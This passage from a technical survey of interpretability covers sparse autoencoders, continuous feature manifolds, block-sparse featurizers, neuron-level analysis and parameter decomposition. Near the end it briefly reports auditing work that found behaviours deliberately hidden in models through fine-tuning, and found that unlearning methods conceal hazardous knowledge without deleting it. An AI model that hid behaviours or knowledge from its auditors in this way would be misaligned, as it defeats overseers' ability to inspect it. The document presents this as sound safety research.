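| Two signed coordinates | −0.22 and 0.97 | six or seven |
| Four non-negative atoms | 0.22 (left) and 0.97 (up) | three or four |
| Seven atoms, one per day | 1 | one |

All three codes represent the seven days exactly. The third is the easiest to label and has the fewest active latents, but its latents look like seven unrelated facts. In the four-atom code, the "up" latent is active on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, so someone who saw only those examples might label it "midweek", which is accurate but doesn't show that the latent is half of a coordinate.

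For a concept that takes every value around the circle, single atoms can only approximate. With 12 evenly spaced atoms and the nearest one active, the code misses 2.3% of the squared length on average, and with 36 it misses 0.25%. To keep the error below 0.01 everywhere would take 315 atoms. Dalili and Mahdavi proved a general version. If a concept fills part of a d-dimensional space and only k atoms may be active for it, with k less than d, the necessary number of atoms grows at least as fast as

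(1/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where ε is the permitted error relative to the length of the vector. With one active atom, ten times the accuracy takes ten times as many atoms for a circle and a hundred times as many for a sphere. Once k reaches d, d atoms with signed strengths are enough.

The L1 penalty also favours many atoms. The total strength in the four-atom code averages 1.27 around the circle, compared with about 1 for a fine tiling. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that even when a set of perpendicular atoms already spans the concept's subspace, adding any other direction in that subspace lowers the best achievable L1 loss. The proof doesn't cover TopK SAEs, where the limit on active latents favours many atoms instead.

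The mean-difference method also fails on the circle. Tuesday minus Monday is (−0.38, 0.78), but Friday minus Thursday is (0, −0.87), which points in almost the opposite direction (cosine −0.90). The seven steps from one day to the next add up to zero, so averaging them to get a steering vector for "the following day" would give the zero vector, even though the model represents the order of the days. Each step is a rotation by the same angle, which a single contrastive component can't express.

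### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues generalise the linear representation hypothesis by letting each part of the sum be a point on a manifold:

x = m1 + m2 + ... 

Each m is a point on one of the few manifolds that are active for the input. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the description reduces to the original hypothesis. The number of coordinates needed to specify a point on a manifold is easy to confuse with the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. A position on a circle takes one number, but the circle occupies a two-dimensional plane. A position on a helix also takes one number, but the helix occupies three dimensions.

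They say that an SAE captures a manifold if one small, fixed set of latents reconstructs all of it:

‖m − (sum of zi·di over the latents i in S)‖ ≤ ε for every point m on the manifold

The set S must be the same for every point and can contain no more latents than the manifold's subspace has dimensions, which is two for a circle. A strict reading of this condition rules out the four-atom code. Two atoms with non-negative strengths can only produce points in the wedge between them, so a standard SAE can capture a circle with two atoms only if the circle lies inside that wedge, away from the origin.

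Their recovery theorem guarantees capture to within an error proportional to λ under three conditions:

- The dictionary contains k atoms that span exactly the manifold's k-dimensional subspace.
- No two atoms in the dictionary have a cosine of 1/(2k − 1) or more, in either direction.
- The SAE reconstructs every point on the manifold with an error of at most λ.

For a circle, the second condition limits the absolute cosine between atoms to ⅓. Both the four-atom and seven-atom codes violate this limit, because opposite atoms in the first have a cosine of −1 and neighbouring atoms in the second have a cosine of 0.62. Large dictionaries with many near-duplicate atoms are unlikely to meet the condition anywhere. The theorem also assumes an idealised decoder that searches for the best code for each input, so it has limited bearing on a trained encoder. It shows that a dictionary of directions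 can in principle represent a curve as a whole, and its conditions help to explain why trained dictionaries seldom do.

If an SAE uses more atoms to represent a manifold than the manifold has dimensions, each latent can respond to one patch of it. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling and compare it to place cells, hippocampal neurons that each fire in one part of an animal's surroundings. Tiling takes two forms. In shattering, different regions use almost entirely different latents, as in the code with one atom per day. In dilution, several latents are active at each point and the sets for nearby points overlap, but no small group covers the whole manifold. A code with 36 atoms around the circle would be diluted if the five nearest each point were active.

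### Forty-eight known manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues tested which of these outcomes training produces, using artificial activation vectors with 128 dimensions. They made 48 manifolds, six versions each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and straight segments. Every vector was the sum of points on four of these manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms on two million such vectors, varying the number of active latents from 3 to 25. They then measured how much of a manifold's contribution the SAE could rebuild from only as many latents as the manifold's subspace has dimensions.

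Capture was best with about four active latents. It got worse with fewer because unrelated manifolds shared latents, and with more because redundant latents diluted each manifold. That is a little surprising, because four of these manifolds together occupy about ten dimensions on average, so fully capturing all four should take ten or more active latents. A separate analysis of which latents go together gave its clearest results with 8 to 16 active latents.

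### What trained SAEs do with a curve

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and analysed those that explained roughly 85% of the variance or more. None captured the known manifolds compactly. Allowing more latents per manifold kept improving the reconstruction even when the number of latents was well above the manifold's dimension, as dilution predicts.

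Individual latents covered local patches. On the weekday circle, each day's region had its own most active latent. For years, most SAEs had some latents that were active every ten years, following the last digit, and others that indicated the decade. The years are a less convincing case of fragmentation because a year is written as digits, and the model may well represent the last digit as a separate property.

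There are two ways to read these results, and both seem correct. The first is that the SAEs lose little of the geometry. Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt their curve from just ten latents of a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, with two or three active at a time. The rebuilt curve closely followed the averages for all 150 character counts, with slight kinks near the atoms. Their paper treats the latents and the curve as two valid descriptions of one object. When Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs, the atoms matched poorly, but the SAEs agreed well on where points lay along a known manifold. If different SAEs can describe the same manifold with different atoms, that would also explain some of the unstable latents in recurring subspaces.

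The other reading is that single latents mislead. A latent active between 35 and 55 characters seems to detect medium-length lines. Its description doesn't show that nine other latents cover the rest of the same scale, or that an attention head compares the whole scale with another one. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeated the line-break analysis on open models and found latents with similar hill-shaped responses, whose automatic descriptions often missed their role in counting. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of assembling an explanation from so many pieces a "complexity tax". They could avoid it here because they knew which quantity to look for, but researchers often don't.

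### Finding the latents that belong together

If a curve's latents are scattered through a dictionary of thousands, they can be grouped after training. Engels and colleagues grouped atoms by cosine similarity, which works for some codes, such as the seven weekday atoms, which form a chain where each has a cosine of 0.62 with the next. But it would split up the four-atom code, because any two of its atoms are either perpendicular or opposite.

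Bhalla and colleagues group latents by when they are active, using the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. They record each latent as s = +1 if it is active on an input and s = −1 if not, then fit this formula for the probability of a whole pattern:

p(s) ∝ exp(sum of Jij·si·sj over all pairs + sum of hi·si)

The number hi accounts for how often latent i is active in general. The coupling Jij describes the direct relationship between latents i and j, with the other latents held fixed. A coupling of −1 multiplies the probability of patterns in which exactly one of the two is active by e², or about 7.4, relative to patterns in which both or neither is active. Ordinary correlations would also link two latents that merely depend on a third.

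The signs of the couplings help distinguish the outcomes. When a group of latents captures a manifold, the couplings are mostly positive because the latents are active together. When the manifold is shattered, they are mostly negative because the latents exclude each other, and when it is diluted, they are mixed. The method therefore looks for groups with strong couplings of either sign, then checks whether each group's codes are low-dimensional.

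The Ising couplings cleanly separated the latents of three known manifolds (colours, days and temperature), while ordinary correlations and cosine similarities between atoms did not. This test used only three latents per manifold, and a simpler measure, how often one latent is active when another is, worked about as well. When applied to a whole BatchTopK SAE, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new one related to measurement error in scientific writing. Bhalla and colleagues call such grouping a workaround, because latents that belong to several manifolds make the couplings less distinct.

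### Steering with one tile

Suppose an activation vector is at Monday, (1, 0), and a researcher adds the Thursday atom at strength 1. The result, (0.10, 0.43), points halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday and is less than half as long as any vector on the circle. Tripling the strength gives (−1.70, 1.30), which is within 12° of Thursday but more than twice the normal length. To land on Thursday, the researcher also has to subtract Monday, so that the total change is the difference between the two days.

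Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is one reason steering with single latents is often weak or erratic. A latent that covers part of a curve is a local direction, and pushing along it moves the activation off the curve, into regions where later layers may respond unpredictably. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't compare single-latent steering with movement along the curve on the same task. The explanation also can't account for failures on concepts that are single directions.

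The choice of intervention depends on what the researcher wants to change. Dalili and Mahdavi steered Mistral-7B with a whole group of month-related atoms. Adding the group's vector raised the total probability of month names from 5.6% to 78.7%, and removing the group's component where a month was due cut it from 86.1% to 40.9%. These interventions control whether the model names a month. Changing which month it names requires moving the representation around the circle, and they showed that this also changes the predictions.

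### Signals that are nearly always on

Besides continuous concepts, which don't fit well with the assumption that a part is one direction, some signals conflict with the assumption that parts are usually absent. For example, every token has a position in its sentence, so it could be useful for a network to represent position all the time. Many SAEs contain latents that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, and researchers had suspected that these dense latents were training artifacts.

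Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents reflect signals in the network's activations or are artifacts of SAE training. Using Gemma 2 2B, they removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned hardly any dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. So the dense signals are in the network's activations. The experiment can't show that each dense latent matches one feature, because any set of directions spanning the same subspace would give the same result.

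Most latents that are active on more than 30% of tokens come in pairs with nearly opposite atoms and nearly opposite encoder directions. This is the four-atom trick applied to a line. The network represents one signed quantity, and the SAE needs two latents for it, one for each sign. Labelling the two separately would hide that they are opposite ends of one scale.

Sun and colleagues identified several kinds of dense latent. Some track the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. Some respond to nouns, verbs and other content words, and some in the last layers promote next tokens that start with a particular letter. Others lie in directions that barely affect which token the model predicts. Removing one of these latents changed how spread out the model's prediction was, and most of the effect disappeared when they froze the model's final rescaling step.

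One kind of dense latent seems to change its meaning from text to text. One pair of these latents separated facts about a casino from its search for a buyer in one article, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering with such pairs pushed the continuation towards the topic the latent had accompanied in that text. A language model acting as judge found 2% to 5% of the results unclear when it compared them with examples from the same text, and 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. Part of this gap is to be expected, since a continuation resembles its own text anyway. If these latents do change their meaning between texts, they are not compositional parts, because they don't make the same contribution wherever they occur. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

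### Matching pursuit, one atom at a time

An ordinary encoder computes all its readings at once. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) replaces it with matching pursuit, an older algorithm from sparse coding that chooses atoms in sequence. The resulting MP-SAE encodes a vector as follows:

1. Start with the input, minus a constant vector, as the residual.
2. Take the dot product of the residual with every atom, and pick the atom with the largest.
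3. Add that dot product to the atom's strength.
4. Subtract the atom's contribution from the residual, and return to step 2 until the chosen number of rounds is complete.

Training adjusts the atoms so that this procedure reconstructs the activation vectors well. Take the earlier dictionary with d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (−0.6, 0.8) and d3 = (−0.6, −0.8), and the input (1.4, 0.8), which is 2·d1 + 1·d2:

| Round | Dot products with d1, d2, d3 | Atom and amount added | Residual afterwards |
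|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40, −0.20, −1.48 | d1, 1.40 | (0, 0.80) |
| 2 | 0, 0.64, −0.64 | d2, 0.64 | (0.38, 0.29) |
| 3 | 0.38, 0, −0.46 | d1, 0.38 | (0, 0.29) |
| 4 | 0, 0.23, −0.23 | d2, 0.23 | (0.14, 0.10) |

The reading for d2 is negative at first but turns positive after the algorithm subtracts d1. After four rounds the strengths are 1.78 and 0.87, and they approach the correct values of 2 and 1 with more rounds. By symmetry, the algorithm does equally well on 2·d1 + 1·d3, which the ordinary encoder in the earlier example got badly wrong.

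After each round, the residual is perpendicular to the atom just chosen, but not necessarily to earlier ones, so round 3 returns to d1. A variant called orthogonal matching pursuit readjusts all the chosen strengths each round. The perpendicular residual suits hierarchies in which a general concept is perpendicular to its special cases but the special cases overlap. The encoder can first account for "animal" and then use what remains to select "dog" or "cat". On artificial trees with this structure, MP-SAEs reproduced the relationships within and between levels better than other SAEs, including Matryoshka SAEs. They were also more expressive on the image models CLIP and DINOv2.

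A user can run more rounds than in training without increasing the reconstruction error, whereas TopK SAEs often get worse when the user changes k. Each round requires one pass over the dictionary, but this is still much less computation than FISTA's hundreds of iterations.

Picking the best single atom at each step also has the drawback of favoring merged atoms. If the dictionary contains an atom for red squares, matching pursuit picks it before "red" or "square", because its dot product with a red square is larger. Matching pursuit finds better codes, but its units are still single directions, so on the weekday circle it would use the same scattered atoms as before.

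### Blocks instead of directions

Several methods from 2026 use a small subspace as the unit of the dictionary. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) introduced block-sparse featurizers, which give each concept a block of several atoms and encode it as a vector of signed numbers, one per atom. For each input, one version keeps the k blocks whose vectors have the largest norms and sets the others to zero. The norm of a block's vector shows how strongly the concept is present, and its direction shows where on the manifold the input lies. A circle of weekdays, for example, would need one block of two atoms.

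On artificial data made by summing known manifolds, single blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance in a manifold's contribution, compared with about 53% for a single latent in a TopK SAE. This comparison favours blocks because the data have exactly the structure the method assumes, and a single latent can't represent a curve. Real activations are a more informative test, and on those from the image model DINOv3, blocks gave a more compact description than single directions at the same accuracy.

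Much of the reduction in description length comes from needing fewer bits to record which units are active. Naming 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits. If each block has three atoms, naming the 30 active atoms out of 3,000 individually would take about 239 bits. The description was shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions. Even when Fel and colleagues allowed blocks 16 dimensions, the average block used only about three.

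They also revisited the classic result that different neurons in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, respond to curves of different orientations. A single block stayed active for all orientations and represented them as one closed loop, while each neuron or SAE latent had covered only a segment of it.

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, ran an independent test with 64 straight and 64 curved features in 128 dimensions. They also gave the SAE the benefit of grouping its latents after training:

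| Method | Features independent | Features correlated |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped afterwards (better of two methods) | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The scores are the average share of variance recovered. Blocks scored highest, and their scores didn't fall when features tended to occur together. But some manifolds were still split between two blocks, each covering different dimensions, even when there were as many blocks as features. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced this splitting by allowing only the stronger of two overlapping blocks to be active on a given input, which raised the share of manifolds recovered well from 77% to 90%. They tested this fix only on artificial data. In real image models, they found that most features were split across several blocks.

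Dalili and Mahdavi's version, SASA, brings the idea to language models. They compared 4,096 groups of six atoms with three kinds of SAE that had the same total number of atoms, all trained on GPT-2:

| Measure | Best of the three SAEs | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Absorption in ten concept families | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Identifying the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
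| Automatic description score | 88.4% | 83.2% |
| Prediction quality kept after reconstruction | 99.7% | 98.7% |

The third row is the most relevant to continuous concepts. For example, a classifier had to identify which weekday a text mentioned, using either one group or up to six latents chosen for detecting weekdays in general. The budgets were equal, but choosing latents this way puts tiles at a disadvantage, since six of them may not cover seven days. The test in the second row favours SASA more clearly, because it compared whole groups with single latents. The lower description score is a real drawback, and may arise because one short description has to cover several related values.

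Other designs differ in how they combine subspaces. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space into regions, each with its own low-dimensional structure. Fel and colleagues object that this treats an activation vector as belonging to one region at a time, when several concepts are usually present together. On their artificial data, the method recovered 38% of the variance, and 88% after they changed the decoder to sum the regions' contributions. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (November 2026) adds information about the objects in an image to the training of blocks.

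Block size remains a problem for all methods with fixed blocks, since a straight feature needs one dimension and a helix needs three. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that three-dimensional blocks merged up to three unrelated straight features. They also tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but training failed to match features with blocks of the right size in every version they tested. SASA has a penalty that shrinks unused dimensions. On artificial data, the penalty reduced the effective dimensions of groups matched to one-dimensional features from about seven to four.

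## Neurons and weights as alternative units

SAEs, difference vectors and block dictionaries all start from a network's activation vectors. These vectors depend on the input texts or images as well as on the network, so a dictionary can describe them well and still include parts that the network doesn't compute with. Some researchers have therefore gone back to using the network's own neurons and weights as units.

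### Features of the activations and features of the model

Apollo Research's January 2025 post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which help explain the statistical structure of the activation vectors, from features of the model, which the network uses in its own computations. Apollo Research argues that decomposing one layer's vectors in isolation will probably yield features of the activations.

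A commenter on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* illustrated this with a curve. Suppose the inputs to a layer lie on a complicated curve in a plane, and the layer only rotates the plane. The rotation would be the same for any other data, so it doesn't depend on the curve. An SAE trained on the layer's output would still cover the curve with latents.

Composition raises the same difficulty. Suppose every input has three active features from one set of nine and three from another set of nine. A dictionary of 18 separate atoms needs six per input, while a dictionary with an atom for each of the 81 combinations needs nine (3 × 3). A well-tuned SAE will learn the 18. But the network might compute with the 81 combinations because its later layers can use them more easily. The SAE would then find compositional structure that the network doesn't use. Earlier examples, such as the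 red square, had the opposite error. Both errors occur because the number of active latents doesn't depend on what later layers do with the vector.

Several commenters thought these criticisms were good but didn't justify the title. One reply was that interventions can show whether the network uses a direction. The post's authors agreed that this gives some information but doubted that it could distinguish a true feature from a direction that merely has a high cosine similarity to one.

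Another commenter argued that it makes no difference whether an SAE lists "red square" and "red circle" or just "red". If those are the only red things, their effects on later layers add up to the effect of "red", and a reader learns which concepts are present either way. The authors replied that the same argument would justify using raw neurons, which describe the activations with no error. In their view, the whole purpose of a decomposition is to work out the network's features from its later computations, so a method that leaves this step to the reader fails.

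They also said they had no conclusive argument, which is why the title includes "may". That caution seems right, because the examples show that a dictionary can go wrong in this way but not how often it does. Ma and colleagues' finding that the effects of SAE latents add up better than those of random mixtures suggests that SAEs learn at least something about the computation.

One possible remedy is to use gradients, which measure how much later quantities would change if the activations changed. In a toy example from the post, a commenter recovered the correct direction from gradients after activation-based methods had failed. Another participant had found it very hard to train dictionaries on gradient-based quantities.

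### What a neuron adds

When the post's authors brought up neurons, they meant it as a reason to reject the reply. By late 2026, several groups were seriously proposing neurons as the unit of analysis. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, write the output of an MLP layer as

a1·v1 + a2·v2 + ... + aN·vN

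Here ai is the activation of neuron i, a number that depends on the input. The vector vi is one column of the layer's output matrix and is the same for every input. So a neuron can only add a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream.

In most current models, a neuron computes two dot products with the layer's input. It passes one of them, the gate, through a smooth version of the ReLU and multiplies the result by the other. If the gate is 3 and the other dot product is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron adds −5.7·vi. If the gate is −3 instead, the activation is about 0.3. Because activations can have either sign, researchers often describe a neuron's positive and negative sides separately and call them poles.

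The formula has the same form as an SAE's decoder, so an MLP layer's output is already an exact sum over a dictionary. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer has 14,336 neurons writing to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so this built-in dictionary has 3.5 times as many atoms as dimensions. However, nothing in training pushes the layer to use few atoms per input or to give each atom a single meaning.

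### Cammarata on the classic evidence

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because neurons seemed unreadable. *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper on image models, described a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) found clear examples of both single-meaning neurons and superposition in language models. In the same year, an OpenAI project found that about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

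In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the classic evidence. One famous example is a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019 in the image classifier InceptionV1, where a car feature in one layer seemed to spread over a set of dog neurons in the next. They concluded that the network stored the car in a combination of unrelated neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the structure this interpretation requires. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata also argues that the neuron that responded to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both.

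The other evidence was InceptionV1's last layer, where almost no neurons had a clear meaning. Cammarata blames problems in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. After adding architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep networks learn, Cammarata found that 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where larger networks had one for each kind, but they didn't combine unrelated things.

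The most persuasive part of the argument is that the mixtures should have remained in a network of the same size if a shortage of neurons had caused them.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect patterns related to those it already detects as training proceeds. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

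These percentages depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. A test that accepts "iy" and "do it yourself" as one category is hard to fail, since an imaginative reader can connect almost any two things. It would help if raters judged real neurons alongside artificial mixtures without knowing which were which.

### Sparsity, description and prediction

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), the companion study from Cammarata's company, Goodfire, reports quantitative results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of the model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. When the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

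They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped the results into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all the causal effect. They still think some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

To test descriptions, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote down what each one does. A second model then used the descriptions in three ways:

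- It predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
- It predicted the neuron's activation token by token. Using these predictions in place of a deleted neuron's activations undid 73% of the damage that the researchers considered restorable.
- It wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

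The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because random passages are seldom close to a neuron's topic. The 73% figure is better evidence because it depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron, but it covers only strong activations, where descriptions are most accurate. Tigges and colleagues argue that these activations also matter most to the model's computation.

### Share of neurons or number of neurons

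The sparsity result came from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about twentyfold. It rose in the other three families of ordinary, non-expert models too:

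| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for each token, or about 4,600 in each of its 62 layers. The SAEs in earlier sections mostly use between 40 and 160 latents. The comparison isn't exact, because an SAE leaves out part of the vector, and using SAE reconstructions at every layer at once would probably raise the loss by more than 2.9%. Even so, a list of 286,000 neurons is a long description of how a model predicts one word, although the neurons are readable.

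Mixture-of-experts models may also seem to rely on fewer and more specialized neurons than they do. Tigges and colleagues left one always-active expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons that the Goodfire model kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. In two other models, the router had already grouped similar tokens together, which explained much of why neurons in the experts seemed to respond to an unusually narrow range of tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet checked for this effect in the Goodfire model.

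A single behaviour can require far fewer neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control subject–verb agreement, and that circuits made of neurons were as sparse as circuits made of SAE latents. This is consistent with inneratom-ai's counts, which cover everything that affects the model's predictions, while a circuit has to account for only one choice, such as "is" or "are".

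### Reading the output instead of the input

A neuron that fires on unrelated inputs may still have the same effect each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds "John" to the residual stream when a text is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when it is about the Gospel writer. An automatic description based on the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention the name.

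Shone and Dunlap, both of Anthropic, examined what neurons contribute to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This matters because representations seem to change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers.

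By this standard, the "John" neuron is a good compositional part, because it makes the same contribution in very different contexts. The standard is also easier to meet than Cammarata's, because a neuron can meet it even if nobody can say in advance which contexts will activate it.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with trained methods. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activate them and their effects on the output. The chosen neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE latents likewise did worse than linear probes in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests. For steering, the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

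Neurons were also useful for comparing a fine-tuned model with the original, since each neuron has a counterpart in the other model. They helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden through fine-tuning. Comparing neurons also suggested that most of the "unlearning" methods Shone and Dunlap tested hide hazardous knowledge instead of deleting it as intended. Two separately trained SAEs would be harder to compare directly, because many of their latents don't match.

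### Unusual inputs and other objections

Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives outsiders an unrealistic idea of the field. Most neurons could be readable even if Hilton is right, since knowing what each of a million neurons does is much less than knowing how they work together.

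testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised a more specific objection, that the results may depend on the texts Goodfire used. Researchers want interpretability partly to anticipate what a model will do in situations nobody has tested, so explanations should be more informative than simply reading the prompt. testingthewaters suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, tokens that are known to cause strange behaviour, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

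Because of this objection, neurons only partly escape the argument about features of the activations. A neuron's output vector is part of the network and doesn't change with the input text, but a description of when the neuron fires is based on sample texts. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which such descriptions changed with the dataset. Texts that a model wrote from Tigges and colleagues' descriptions produced higher activations than any text in the sample, so they go slightly beyond it. But these texts test whether a neuron responds to more of what its description says, so they can't show that it stays inactive on a jailbreak.

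A 2.9% rise in average loss could hide the same problem, because deleting weak activations might do little harm on ordinary text but a lot on rare inputs.

### Where superposition could remain

A network can have readable neurons and still have superposition. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons across its 32 layers, all writing to the same 4,096-dimensional residual stream, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular. If many of these neurons represent different features, the residual stream holds far more features than it has dimensions, even if each neuron represents only one.

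Linsefors expects this arrangement in networks that are close to full capacity. One reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Another is that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream than in the MLP neurons, where Linsefors doubts that the benefits would justify correcting the resulting errors. A dictionary for the residual stream could therefore remain useful even if MLP layers never needed one.

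Neurons can be readable without each concept having its own neuron. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so the fact was spread across neurons but still readable. Researchers still have to find which combination of neurons represents such a fact.

### Groups of neurons that recur

Shafran and colleagues look for these combinations with semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF). They record an MLP layer's neuron activations over many tokens in a table A, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximate it by a product:

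A ≈ Z·Y

Each column of Z is a feature, a pattern of activation across the neurons. Y lists how strongly each feature is present at each token. Only Z can have negative entries, so a feature may include neurons with negative activations. Training alternates between updating Z and Y. Each time it updates a feature, it keeps only that feature's largest entries, so that each feature involves few neurons. Multiplying a feature by the layer's output matrix gives its direction in the residual stream.

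Suppose the activations of three neurons are (2, 1, 0) at "Monday" and (2, 0, 1) at "Tuesday". With two features, Z can contain exactly these two patterns. The first neuron is active in both patterns, and the other two distinguish the days. Applying the method again to the two patterns with a single feature gives their average, (2, 0.5, 0.5), which represents weekdays in general.

Shafran and colleagues found this structure in real models. Features for different weekdays shared a core set of neurons, while neurons exclusive to each day promoted or suppressed particular day names. Repeating the factorisation merged features for JavaScript and Python into one for programming. This merging is the reverse of feature splitting, and the shared part consists of actual neurons in the network.

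The experiments used 100 to 400 features per layer in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2. In the detection test, a language model described each feature, then wrote five sentences about the concept and five neutral ones. More than 75% of the features matched the sentences about their concept better than the neutral ones, which was about as good as public SAEs. In steering, the features did better than both SAEs and mean differences, although mean differences have the advantage of labelled examples.

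SNMF also did better at detection than SAEs of the same size trained on the same data, but those SAEs trained poorly, and the researchers think more tuning would improve them. A few hundred features can't cover everything a layer represents. Since SNMF finds patterns in activations, it could still pick out groups of neurons that are active together only because of the data. The steering results are evidence against this for the features that passed, but not for every group.

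### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for parts in the network's weights instead. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, another study from Goodfire, split each weight matrix W into simple pieces called subcomponents:

W = U1·V1ᵀ + U2·V2ᵀ + ... + Δ

A subcomponent takes the dot product of the input x with its vector V, multiplies its vector U by the result, and adds this to the output. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle features in superposition. Δ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents don't capture, and training keeps it small.

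The subcomponents have to add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should be necessary for any one input. A separate network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance at each token, from 0 (it can be removed without changing the output) to 1 (it can't). Training lowers these values while requiring the output to stay the same when unimportant subcomponents are removed, wholly or partly, in any combination.

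The words "in any combination" matter because subcomponents can cancel each other out. Suppose two subcomponents add 5 and −5 to the same quantity. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that only removed all the unimportant pieces together could call them both unimportant, even though removing just one changes the result by 5. There are too many combinations to try them all, so adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) searches for the removals that change the result most and trains against those.

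The same rule discourages splitting. Suppose one mechanism, M, handles both dogs and cats, and a decomposition has a copy of M for each. The pieces must add up to M, so a third piece, −M, has to cancel the extra copy. On a picture of a dog, only the dog copy should matter. But removing −M alone leaves two copies of M and doubles the output, so the decomposition fails the test. An SAE has no comparable test, because its atoms don't have to add up to anything in the network.

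Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They compared it with transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input. VPD reproduced the model's behaviour better for a given number of active parts, and its parts were about as interpretable as the transcoders' and split less. It also found computations spread over several attention heads, which SAE-like methods have struggled to find. Finally, they used these findings to edit the weights by hand, and changed how the model predicts emoticons as intended.

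This comes closer than an SAE to what Apollo Research asked for, because each part belongs to the network itself and must pass a test of what the network does without it. The test still runs on sample texts, so testingthewaters' objection also applies here. The model is more than 100 times smaller than Llama-3.1-8B, and it isn't known how the cost or quality would change at that size.

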